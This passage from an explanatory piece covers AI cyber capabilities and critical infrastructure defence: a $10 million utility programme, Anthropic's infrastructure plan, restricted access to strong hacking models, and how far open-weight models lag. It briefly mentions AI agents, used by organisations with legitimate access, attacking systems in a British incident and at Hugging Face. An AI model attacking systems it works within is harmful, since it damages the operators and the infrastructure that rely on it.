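- **Small utilities:** Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute put $10 million into tools and training for up to 500 utilities, as Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reported.

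The last programme averages $20,000 per utility if all 500 places are filled. It is open only to utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue, which would exclude a typical owner of a large reactor. Nuclear plants could still benefit indirectly, because they need the grid for outside power and buy equipment from some of the same manufacturers.

Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it was unclear how the company's partners would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities, or who would pay for the computing. Constantin reported that Anthropic itself called critical infrastructure "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". For example, a model can find a flaw in a pump controller, but the plant would still need a spare pump to use during the repair.

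### Restricted models and the open-weight limit

AI companies also try to keep their most capable models away from attackers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes both companies as moving towards selective access, helping decide which defenders may use the strongest hacking abilities. The aim is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools.

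Just Security argued that this gives defenders a head start but only slows the spread of such abilities. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected that restrictions don't stop attackers from getting capable models but do deny those models to defenders the companies have not selected, which could easily include a small utility. The help programmes partly address this objection, but only for organisations that get a place.

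Restrictions also don't protect against an agent that a company itself has installed. Organisations with legitimate access were using both the models in the British incident and those that attacked Hugging Face.

The biggest limit is open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after publishing them. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in these models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. That goes too far if the restrictions still provide some delay, and there are now several estimates of its length.

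In July, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten in 2025. Barry reached a similar figure with a different index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Open models also matched the large advances of spring 2026 about as quickly, which AISI had not assumed they would. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model whose weights came out in November performed about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's model from June, though neither completed the hardest range.

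A plant can find and disconnect a forgotten modem within five months, but it often can't patch a reactor's control equipment that quickly, because many reactors stop for refuelling only every 18 to 24 months.
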